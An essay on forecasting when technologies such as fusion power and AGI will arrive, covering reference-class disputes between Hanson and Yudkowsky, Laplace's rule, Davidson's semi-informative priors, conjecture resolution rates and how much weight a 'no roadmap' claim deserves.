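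A nuclear chain reaction grows by itself once each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split, and it dies out below that threshold. Someone who compares AI with a chain reaction should say where the threshold in AI lies. The usual candidate is the point at which AI systems improve AI faster than people can. The fairly regular growth of METR's time horizons neither shows that such a threshold exists nor rules one out.

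The electric motor is a better comparison for forecasting how fast people will adopt a machine that already works. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and rearrange work to benefit from the motors. Because this history is about adoption, it does not conflict with the comparison to flight. Flying also took roughly half a century after the first airplane to become an ordinary way to travel. Two people who argue over these comparisons may agree about the technology but be forecasting different events.

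### "Reference class tennis"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, have argued about such comparisons for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (2005) denied that there was any outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought that no past situation was similar enough and that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what it should show.

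Hanson (2005) disagreed. He had suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike any other, and counting how many of those events happened. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposes that set of cases already has a good idea of the answer, and asked why Hanson did not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that forecasts built from the details of a case go wrong so often that "even a crude outside view" usually does better. He pointed out that simple formulas often beat expert intuition, but the evidence for this comes mostly from judgments that people make repeatedly, such as which students will do well, so it is less relevant to an event that happens once.

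Hanson later proposed a narrower class, the occasions when growth sped up. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, gives the doubling times as 34 million years for the size of animal brains, 230,000 years for the number of human hunters, 860 years for the number of farmers, and about 15 years for today's industrial economy. Hanson inferred that the next period of growth would have a doubling time of one or two weeks.

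The figures support that answer only loosely. The three speedups were by factors of about 150, 270 and 57, and dividing 15 years by each gives doubling times of about five weeks, three weeks and three months. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a similar factor, about 60, for the most recent speedup, so the industrial figure is reasonably solid. It is harder to justify predicting a fourth speedup from three such different events, since the series switches from the size of brains to the size of populations and then to economic output.

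Others chose different classes. A commenter called taw grouped the expected transformation by AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave those beliefs a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone expecting business as usual would look much too cautious. He called the exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterward which of these precedents it resembled, but that will be too late to help anyone predict it.

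Yudkowsky allows the outside view when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. A student's next homework assignment meets this condition, and so does a city's next rail line. The rule is useful, but it excludes less than Yudkowsky suggests, because a new case can meet it easily when the old cases are very mixed. AI may differ from penicillin, television and the suspension bridge no more than they differ from one another. The rule would then allow comparing AI with every technology that people once tried to forecast, although the outcomes would vary so much that the forecast would be very wide.

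### Tested ideas and underlying causes

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was unfair to describe him as trying to end the argument, since Hanson had spent years discussing the details. In his comments on the 2010 essay, he wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are. Because anyone can invent a new mechanism to explain a distant future, he prefers concepts that many researchers have found useful on problems they could check, such as economic growth rates. He does not claim that only one analogy is correct.

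Hanson's later essay *Vet Abstractions* suggests ways to test a concept, such as applying it to known cases and comparing its results with those of related concepts. He thinks the main fault of discussions about AI risk is too little testing of this kind. A reader replied that respected communities can be wrong for a long time, as doctors were before the 20th century, and that only checkable results correct them. The objection seems right, though Hanson's tests partly meet it because they use concrete examples.

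Yudkowsky's main reply is that a well-measured regularity may depend on something the new technology will change. He borrows the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that the relation economists had observed between inflation and unemployment would not hold if policy changed. Computer chips improved at a steady rate while people designed them. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the design, it would be strange to expect the same rate. For such cases, Yudkowsky recommends reasoning about causes, but only to reach loose conclusions about the direction of change.

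The speed of computer processors offers a partial test. For decades, chips carried out successive operations faster and faster, through several changes of hardware, until the trend broke in about 2004. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) cites the break as a success for reasoning about causes, because engineers knew that smaller components would cause problems with power and heat. A researcher who later checked the industry's reports for Muehlhauser found a less impressive record. The reports had warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would, and the published targets for speed stayed much too high until 2007. Understanding the causes helped engineers warn of the problem without enabling them to forecast it well, which is about as much as Yudkowsky claims for such reasoning.

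### Should forecasters drop the term?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, thinks the term "outside view" has made the dispute worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He also lists things people call the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists.

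His main complaint is that people now cite the experiments, which supported using statistics from similar cases, to justify what may be only a hunch. His rough impression is that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class. He recommends naming the actual method, such as "trend extrapolation" or "analogy", and doesn't object to any of the methods when they are used appropriately.

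This advice is good and easy to follow. A reader who is told "I am extrapolating a trend" knows to ask which trend. But people can misuse the replacement terms too, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that some already call a loose analogy reference class forecasting. Better labels also don't help the couple choose between base rates of 40 and 70 percent for the same kitchen.

### Using several classes at once

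Muehlhauser proposes using many outside views and weighting them by relevance. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, then adjust for something these leave out, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it.

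David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, reaches a similar conclusion in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), but stresses that every reference class comes from a model of how the world works. His example is how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's leader died after giving up his weapons program, but Kim is its only member. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different ideas about what might kill him.

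Manheim's experience with share prices supports his emphasis on models. In a forecasting tournament, some of his colleagues based their forecasts on past price movements. He estimated the likely range from the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect a share to move, and reports that he did far better. He knew which numbers to use because he had a good model of what sets share prices. Nobody has an equally good model of what determines when a new technology will arrive.

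In 2023 an interviewer asked Kahneman how to choose a reference class. He deferred to Flyvbjerg, but guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick more than one class, look at the statistics of each and think more if they disagree. Under this approach, disagreement is a sign that something is missing, whereas a weighted average can hide the disagreement.

Averaging also requires the forecaster to choose which examples to include. Suppose someone gives an AI system a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035 if it resembles fusion and a 60 percent chance if it resembles flight. With equal weights, the average is 35 percent. Adding the chain reaction as another example of sudden success, also at 60 percent, raises it to 43 percent. Then adding quantum computers and flying cars, at 10 percent each like fusion, lowers it to 30 percent. The forecast changes each time even though the forecaster has learned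 nothing new about AI. Unequal weights do not solve this problem, because the list of possible classes has no natural end. One reader thought Manheim's essay had not solved the problem of how to judge a reference class, and offered $100 to anyone who could.

Memory is a further source of error. Suppose 20 inventions once seemed close to a sudden breakthrough and 5 succeeded. A forecaster who remembers all 5 successes but only 3 of the 15 failures will calculate a success rate of 63 percent instead of the true 25 percent. Averaging several classes does not help if the forecaster built all of them from memory. Kahneman's curriculum expert also relied on memory, in what McKinsey Quarterly calls an "informal survey", although he did remember many of the failures.

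### What narrows a dispute

Two people who disagree about a comparison can usually make progress by naming the cause that is supposed to apply to both technologies. "AI is like fusion" gives them little to investigate, but they can check a claim about costs and investors, such as "AI will be late because each advance needs a much larger machine that investors will stop paying for." This claim also suggests a better comparison class, made up of technologies whose development costs rose steeply before they earned money, whether or not they were famous for being late.

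They can also agree on the rule for membership before anyone looks up the outcomes. The 1967 list of forecasts that Albright later checked is a good example. Its makers wrote it before they could know which technologies would succeed, so it still includes the failures that everyone has since forgotten. A forecaster assembling a class today can come close to this by choosing an old list and accepting every entry, or by writing down the rule and having someone else collect the cases.

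The 1967 list's forecasts about computers and communication came true much more often than the rest, but the list does not show which part of it applies to AI. A forecaster should report both rates and the assumptions behind each, since a single figure between them would hide the disagreement. If Albright was right that sustained trends in computing explain the gap, the two sides can argue about whether the AI system they are forecasting depends on such a trend, which they may be able to find out.

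## Can base rates alone give a forecast?

A forecaster who cannot settle on a measure or a comparison still knows how long people have tried without success. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace uses that length of time to estimate the probability of success. For fusion power, it gives a chance of about 12 percent within ten years. But the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. With more plausible assumptions about how hard fusion looked at the outset, the estimate can easily fall below 3 percent, and nobody has good data for choosing among those assumptions.

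### Laplace's rule

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before seeing any data. The same reasoning applies to a technology that has not arrived in any year so far.

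If the chance of success each year is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A record of failure therefore shifts weight toward low values of p, in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of success next year is the average of p under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

chance next year = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

The forecaster gets the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then dividing the number of successes by the total number of trials.

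The physicist Lyman Spitzer began a government-funded fusion project at Princeton in 1951. Counting from then, 75 years have passed without a fusion plant that sells electricity, so the chance for 2027 is 1/77. If 2027 also passes without one, the chance for 2028 is 1/78, and so on. The chance of no success in the ten years from 2027 through 2036 is 76/77 × 77/78 × … × 85/86. Almost everything cancels, leaving 76/86, so the chance of success is 10/86, or about 12 percent.

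The rule gives absurd answers for the early years of a project. Someone applying it in 1951 would have given fusion power a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent, though nothing about fusion would have changed. The rule doesn't account for the common knowledge that ambitious engineering projects rarely succeed in their first year.

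### Starting from a lower chance

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's approach but let the forecaster choose the starting point. Davidson wanted to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

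The forecaster picks a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying. A second number, v, sets how firmly to hold that view. The imaginary record now contains v successes (Davidson's "virtual successes") in v/f trials, and after n real failures:

chance next year = v / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. A smaller v makes the chance of success fall faster as failures accumulate. If f is 1/100 and 50 years have passed without success, the chance for the next year is 1/150 when v is 1, 1/600 when v is 0.1, and 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson thought that people would change their minds far too much with a v of 0.1 and far too little with a v of 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

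When v is 1, the yearly chances cancel as before. The chance of success within m more years is:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

This formula also makes f easier to interpret. Before any failures, the chance of success within 1/f − 1 years is one half, so choosing f = 1/50 means starting with even odds of success within 49 years.

| f | Years to an even chance, as judged in 1951 | Chance of fusion power by the end of 2036 |
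|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 7.5% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% |

The failures limit how high the forecast can go much more than how low. When v is 1, no choice of f can raise it above about 12 percent, because 75 failures outweigh even the most optimistic starting estimate. But a low enough f can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, and f = 1/3,000 gives 0.3 percent. A long record of failure is therefore a good reason to doubt that success is imminent, but not to put its chance near zero. Someone who gives fusion a 1 percent chance by 2036 either thought from the start that it would probably take centuries or is relying on other evidence.

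### Which years count as trying

The count should exclude early failures that reveal little about the chance of success. A forecaster might argue that nobody was seriously attempting a reactor-scale plasma until governments agreed to build ITER in 2006, which would leave only 20 failures. With f = 1/2, the ten-year chance then rises from 12 to 32 percent. With f = 1/50 it rises from 7.5 to 13 percent, and with f = 1/300 from 2.6 to 3.0 percent. The last change is small because a forecaster who starts out that pessimistic learns little from the early failures.

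A forecaster could also choose an earlier start date. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so perhaps the search for AGI began in 5000 BC rather than in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence. With f = 1/100, the earlier date cuts the chance of AGI by 2036, as judged in 2020, from 8.9 percent to 0.22 percent. Davidson replied that an ancient year contained much less technological progress than a modern one. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 amounted to only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance was between 4 and 5 percent.

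Effort also changes within the modern period, but counting calendar years as trials gives each year the same weight whether ten people are working on a problem or ten thousand. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. The simpler method of counting every researcher-year equally would have concentrated the forecast for a fast-growing field around a particular decade, which implies more knowledge of the problem's difficulty than anyone has.

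Under the percentage definition, a field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. He took 4.3 percent a year as normal growth and set f so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year counted as roughly two and a half years of normal growth. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

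His last definition counted increases in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Computation was growing faster still, and the central estimate rose to 15 percent. Part of that rise came from giving half the weight to a later start date, when developers first used as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks.

A similar adjustment matters for fusion. If private investment makes each of the next ten years count as three ordinary ones, the chance of a plant by the end of 2036 rises from 7.5 to 19 percent with f = 1/50, and from 2.6 to 7.4 percent with f = 1/300. But the forecaster then has to predict funding, as readers of the 1976 fusion plan had to.

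### Where f comes from

Davidson drew a value or a limit for f from each of four reference classes.

| Reference class | f, for calendar years | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
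| Other high-impact technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The limit from transformative technologies is based on two cases, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress, and reasoned that AGI in particular cannot be more likely than transformative technology in general. The class of other current technologies provides a check on the method, because if a high f were right for every ambitious goal that scientists now have, there should be far more breakthroughs per decade than there are.

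The class he trusted most has the weakest data. In his supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he concedes that he should "ideally" have gathered the success rates of fields with ambitious goals. He instead lists successes, such as steam, which went from its first commercial engine in 1712 to dominating American power by 1860. These successes took 78 years on average, which suggests an f between 1/100 and 1/50. He then divides this estimate by three, partly because the list leaves out failed efforts.

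That correction is a guess. With f = 1/100, half of all such efforts would succeed within 100 years of starting, and with f = 1/300, a quarter would. If the true share were a tenth, f would be about 1/900, and the chance of fusion power by 2036 would be 1 percent. Historians could in principle find out which share is closest. Davidson suggested testing the method on a list of what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, because that list would include the disappointments.

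He settled on a range for f of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. Counting calendar years from 1956, this range gave a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and his best guess gave 4 percent. Laplace's rule would have given 20 percent. After combining the three definitions of a trial and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), describes the choice of reference classes and the adjustments for researchers and computation as its most important parts.

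### The AGI forecast in late 2026

Davidson calculated that his 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not, and today's models still don't meet his definition because they do poorly on some open-ended tasks. The estimate falls mainly because fewer years remain before 2036. With f = 1/300 and calendar years, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. The method treats 2021 to 2026 as six uneventful years.

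AI advanced in those years, as the rapid growth of METR's time horizons shows. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received yearly news only of the resources going into AI research and of whether AGI existed yet. He thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. The same kind of evidence now strongly suggests that such figures are too low, so 4.6 percent would be hard to defend as an overall forecast.

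Even the person in isolation would have had reason to think AGI by 2036 more likely. Davidson's cautious scenario assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. In Davidson's most aggressive scenario, with $100 billion of spending, a high f and a late start date, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 28 percent.

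None of this shows that 8 percent was a bad starting point in 2021. He offered it as a figure to adjust for other evidence, and we don't yet know whether the event will happen. But a forecaster who never adjusted it would have missed most of what people have since learned about AI.

### Conjectures that stay open

Mathematical conjectures are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. They leave better records than technologies do because unsolved conjectures stay on record, while failed technologies are often forgotten. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) covers conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and records when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved.

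Averaging only the solved cases would make the typical wait look too short, because it would leave out the conjectures that are still open. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which includes them. If 40 conjectures are still open after 50 years and mathematicians resolve one in the next year, the estimated share still open falls by one fortieth of its value. An open conjecture that is 30 years old counts toward the estimates for the first 30 years and then drops out.

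AI Impacts found that half of notable conjectures are resolved within about 100 years, and that the time they take closely fits a constant chance of resolution each year. That chance would be about 1/145, close to the 1/170 that Davidson took from the same project.

The constant rate is surprising because, if some conjectures are much harder than others, mathematicians should solve the easy ones first and the rate should fall with age. Perhaps the rate stayed constant because the number of mathematicians kept growing. Assuming a constant rate rather than a falling one raises the forecast. For a conjecture open for 75 years, a constant annual chance of 1/145 gives a 6.7 percent chance of a solution over the next decade. Davidson's formula, with f = 1/145 and v = 1, gives 4.4 percent, because it lowers the annual chance after each year of failure, which is a sign of difficulty.

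AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data. One likely bias is that conjectures proved within a month rarely become famous, so the list may make conjectures look harder to prove than they are. Davidson thought these were the best data he had, but doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

The 100-year half-life may no longer hold for conjectures that are open today, because it comes almost entirely from mathematicians who worked without language models. Scientific American reports that these models have helped with many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding and combining existing results. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models working with varying degrees of independence solved more than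 half of a set of research-level problems called First Proof.

### Does the first trial mean anything?

Nobody could have built a fusion plant in the first year of research, so f is better chosen by thinking about a longer period than by asking for the chance of success in that year. A forecaster who would have expected a wait of 49 years in 1951 can use f = 1/50 for yearly trials or f = 1/589 for monthly ones. Both give 7.5 percent for the next decade, whereas Laplace's rule gave different answers for months and years. The early years are still wrong, because the formula makes the first year the most likely one for success.

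That flaw comes from treating each year as a separate attempt, when researchers build on earlier work. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as in the simple model. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent in the simple model to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

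The models give such similar forecasts because they contain no information about how many achievements are left, so it is possible that only one remains. A forecaster who knows that several remain should expect a longer wait. If a fusion plant still needs two independent achievements, and each has the 7.5 percent chance of happening within ten years implied by 75 failures and f = 1/50, the chance of getting both in that time is 0.6 percent. That is probably too low, because the achievements are unlikely to be independent. More money or better magnets could help with both.

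### Allowing for impossibility

The formula also assumes that success will come eventually if people keep trying. Fusion works in the sun, but perhaps nobody will ever build a plant that can sell its electricity. A forecaster in 1951 could have put 20 percent on that possibility and 80 percent on the formula with f = 1/50.

If a plant is possible, the chance of 75 failures in a row is 49/124, or about 40 percent. If it is impossible, failure is certain. The weight on impossibility should therefore have grown:

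0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.395) ≈ 0.39

The remaining 61 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of success by the end of 2036, which gives 4.6 percent overall.

| f | Weight on impossibility after 75 failures | Chance by 2036 without it | Chance by 2036 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1/50 | 39% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The forecaster who was most optimistic at the start is now the most pessimistic, because someone who expected success almost at once must regard 75 failures as overwhelming evidence that it will never come. Davidson found the same reversal for AGI and took it as a reason to prefer values of f below 1/20.

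The same calculation helps a forecaster who cannot decide among values of f. Suppose the forecaster had given the three values in the table equal weight in 1951 and had given no weight to impossibility. After 75 failures, f = 1/2 keeps only 1 percent of the weight, f = 1/50 has 33 percent and f = 1/300 has 66 percent. Averaging today's three answers with these weights gives a 4.3 percent chance by 2036. An equal-weight average would give 7.2 percent, but it ignores how well each value predicted the failures. The failures almost rule out the most optimistic value, but they favor 1/300 over 1/50 by only two to one.

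## What does the claim that there is no roadmap say about timing?

The number of years researchers have tried and failed doesn't reflect what they know about the work that remains. Sometimes they can say only that there is no roadmap, because nobody can list the remaining steps. This is often only a weak reason to expect a long wait, though listeners usually take it as one. How weak it is depends on what the speaker means by "no roadmap".

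### Four different claims

Some people who say there is no roadmap mean that the target is impossible in principle. For example, nobody can list the steps to building an engine that runs forever without fuel, because such an engine would violate conservation of energy.

Others mean that a particular ingredient is missing. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans recalls the inventor Hiram Maxim, who believed in the late 19th century that he had solved everything about flight except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for the power they produced. Designing better wings could not shorten the wait, which depended on someone developing a different kind of engine.

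Sometimes people know what steps are needed but don't know how to complete one of them. In the late 1990s the chip industry's joint roadmap listed what manufacturers would have to achieve each year and marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet. Most of these red areas, called "red brick walls", began within five years, and engineers found solutions for several of them.

Finally, the speaker may just not see a path. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that its proof would have to come "out of left field" and that "no one has any serious proposal" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Terence Tao*). He said he had no clue, but he did not predict a long wait. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's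 AI model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

### From "nobody can list the steps" to "far off"

People who do predict a long wait are relying on an argument like this:

1. Nobody can list the steps that lead to the target.
2. Steps that nobody can list take a long time to find.
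3. The target is therefore far off.

The premise that there is no roadmap is often less certain than it sounds, because speakers know only their own ideas and what other people have told them. Yudkowsky points out that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most commentators have average knowledge. But most of the dispute is about whether steps that nobody has listed yet take long to find.

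Evans compares the Wright brothers' Flyer with the Bell Rocket Belt, a device from around 1960 that lifted its wearer on jets of hot gas. Both looked like expensive toys. The Flyer could cover 200 meters, and the belt could stay up for 21 seconds. But nothing prevented the Flyer from getting much better, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The belt used almost a liter of fuel per second, so half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes, far more than a person can carry. Evans adds that this judgment does not depend on hindsight, because people already knew it in 1962.

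The belt is a good example of a justified "no roadmap" claim, but it gives little support to the general premise. Its critics had a calculation showing that this kind of belt could not work, so the obstacle was impossibility rather than a lack of ideas. Both machines had also already flown. Evans was asking whether a working device would become useful, while someone forecasting fusion power wants to know when the first plant will work. Knowing that the Flyer had a clear path after its first flight does not help us judge how the problem looked two years earlier.

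Evans does not claim that the lack of a roadmap means a breakthrough is far off. He writes that hoping for something new, without knowing what or when, "is not a plan", which would be true even if the new thing arrived next year. In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), he compared AI research with the Apollo program, whose engineers had a theory of rockets and knew how far away the moon was. AI researchers did not know why their models worked or how far they had to go. Evans concluded that nobody could tell whether they would get there, and his own answer was "Maybe, yes!"

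Mathematical conjectures support the premise better. Many probably lack a known route to a proof for most of the time they are open, and AI Impacts found a half-life of about 100 years. But the yearly chance of a solution hardly depended on a conjecture's age. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the subject compared this wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds, so a correct expectation gives no warning.

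Yudkowsky similarly argues that, to an expert, not seeing how to do something feels the same one year before success as it does thirty years before. He accepts that people who call a technology decades away are sometimes right, but argues that they would probably have said the same if it had been close, partly because they judge the remaining work by their current tools. He estimated in 2017 that a machine learning graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

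This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but the claim still has some value. Some people can see the path before they reach the end. The builders of the SPARC tokamak, for example, can list what remains before they switch it on. If people see a path more often when success is near, then not seeing one is at least slight evidence that success is far off.

### One route is enough

The essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, objects that a technology fails only if every route to it fails. Critics tend to treat a technology as a chain of fixed steps and stop when they find a weak one. If a critic lists five necessary steps and gives each a 50 percent chance, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. But if engineers could try each step in three independent ways, each with a 50 percent chance, they would have an 87.5 percent chance of completing any given step and a 51 percent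 chance of completing all five.

Extra routes also shorten the wait. A single route with a 2 percent chance of success each year has a 50 percent chance of succeeding within about 34 years. With five such independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50 percent in about 7 years. A person who can't see how to finish any of the five might still be wrong to expect a long delay.

Both calculations assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, but real routes often depend on the same missing material or idea. Gwern accepts that a critic can dismiss a whole technology if a law of physics rules out the goal, or if every route depends on one very difficult step. For example, selecting human embryos over many generations in a laboratory would require turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and there is probably only one good way to do that. Chemists could build a genome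 from scratch by several methods, so Gwern expected genome synthesis to succeed sooner, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

The number of possible routes is usually unknown, but a failed search gives some information about it. Suppose that researchers would by now have found any particular route with probability q. If there are k routes, the chance that they have found none is:

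P(none found) = (1 − q)ᵏ

If the search was thorough, with q at 30 percent, the chance of finding nothing is 70 percent if one route exists and 3 percent if ten do, so finding nothing strongly suggests that routes are scarce. A brief search, with q at 1 percent, has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing if one route exists and a 90 percent chance if ten do, so finding nothing is almost uninformative.

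When a thorough search finds no route to a solution, the reason may be that few routes exist or that the available tools are inadequate. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) studied a related case, in which scientists trust a theory partly because nobody has found an alternative. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, this failure is evidence for the theory, because it is more likely if few alternatives exist. But it can be even stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for current science. The difference matters for timing because better tools may not help much if routes are scarce, but could lead to success soon if inadequate tools were the obstacle. Dawid and colleagues include computing and mathematical resources in what makes a problem hard. For the Riemann hypothesis, those resources changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026.

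### How much should the claim change a forecast?

A forecaster can treat a "no roadmap" claim as evidence by asking how much more often people make it when success is far off than when it is near. Call a target near if it will be reached within ten years and far otherwise. The rule for updating the odds is:

new odds of near = old odds of near × P(claim if near) / P(claim if far)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance that success is near, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that informed people say there is no roadmap in 90 percent of cases when success is far off and in 60 percent of cases when it is near. After hearing the claim, the forecaster's odds become 3/7 × 60/90, or 2 to 7, so the chance that success is near falls only to about 22 percent. The table shows how this result depends on how often people make the claim when success is near.

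| Claim made in near cases | Claim made in far cases | Chance of near, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 29% |
| 60% | 90% | 22% |
| 30% | 90% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 4.5% |

These percentages are invented, but they show what a confident pessimist has to believe. Lowering the chance that success is near from 30 percent to 5 percent on this evidence alone requires the claim to be about eight times as common when success is far off as when it is near. Even if people nearly always make the claim when success is far off, they must rarely make it when success is near.

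Agreement among experts adds less evidence than it seems to. If five experts made the claim independently, each with the 90 and 60 percent rates, the chance that the breakthrough is near would fall to about 5 percent. But experts in one field read the same papers and lack the same ideas, so five such claims may provide little more evidence than one.

The argument from ignorance treats a lack of proof for a claim as proof of its opposite, and logic textbooks list it as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) describes the textbook examples as "not unsound but simply weak", which also fits most inferences from a missing roadmap. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) show that failing to find an argument for a claim can count against it, but warn that the same reasoning may apply to the claim's opposite. Someone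 who cannot list the steps to success within ten years often cannot list the obstacles that would prevent it, so counting only the missing steps would bias the forecast toward delay.

### What would make the claim stronger

A named obstacle is more informative than a general lack of ideas. Tao described one for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. One method would prove it if primes made up more than half of a suitably chosen set of numbers, but mathematicians know that the method cannot get past half. Tao could therefore roughly forecast that the next ten years would bring results much closer to the conjecture, but perhaps not a full proof. Others can check whether anyone has got around the obstacle.

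Even so, a named obstacle blocks only the methods it applies to. Tao said a related difficulty ruled out most of the usual techniques for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof Alpöge and Claude found combined new ideas.

The claim is also stronger evidence when it comes from someone close to the work, who would be more likely to know if success were near. An outsider might make the claim in 85 percent of near cases and an insider in 30 percent, which would put them in different rows of the table. In 2026, a few months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Trefor Bazett wrote in Asia Times that the most famous unsolved problems seemed "completely out of reach" for AI and humans alike. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Neither Bazett nor the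 forecasters could have allowed for work they had not heard about. Insiders know about such work, but their daily struggles with current tools can make what remains seem harder than it will be.

Stating a probability also helps. "There is no roadmap" is consistent with success in five years or five hundred, but people can compare "I give it a 5 percent chance by 2036" with the speaker's other forecasts. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the AI experts agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Anyone who knows enough to rule out a breakthrough for decades should find it easier to rule out something within two years.

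### When a roadmap shortens the wait

In the example with rates of 90 and 60 percent, hearing that someone can list the steps would change the forecast more than hearing that nobody can. If people can list the steps in 40 percent of near cases and 10 percent of far ones, the chance that the breakthrough is near rises from 30 to 63 percent. But this assumes that the listed steps lead to the target, and many roadmaps leave out necessary steps.

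Evans thought self-driving cars might be an example. Advances in machine learning around 2013 showed engineers how to build cars that drove fairly well, but the last 10 percent of the problem looked as if it might take 90 percent of the effort and require something new. That approach went further than he feared, and by November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, although California had just barred them from freeways.

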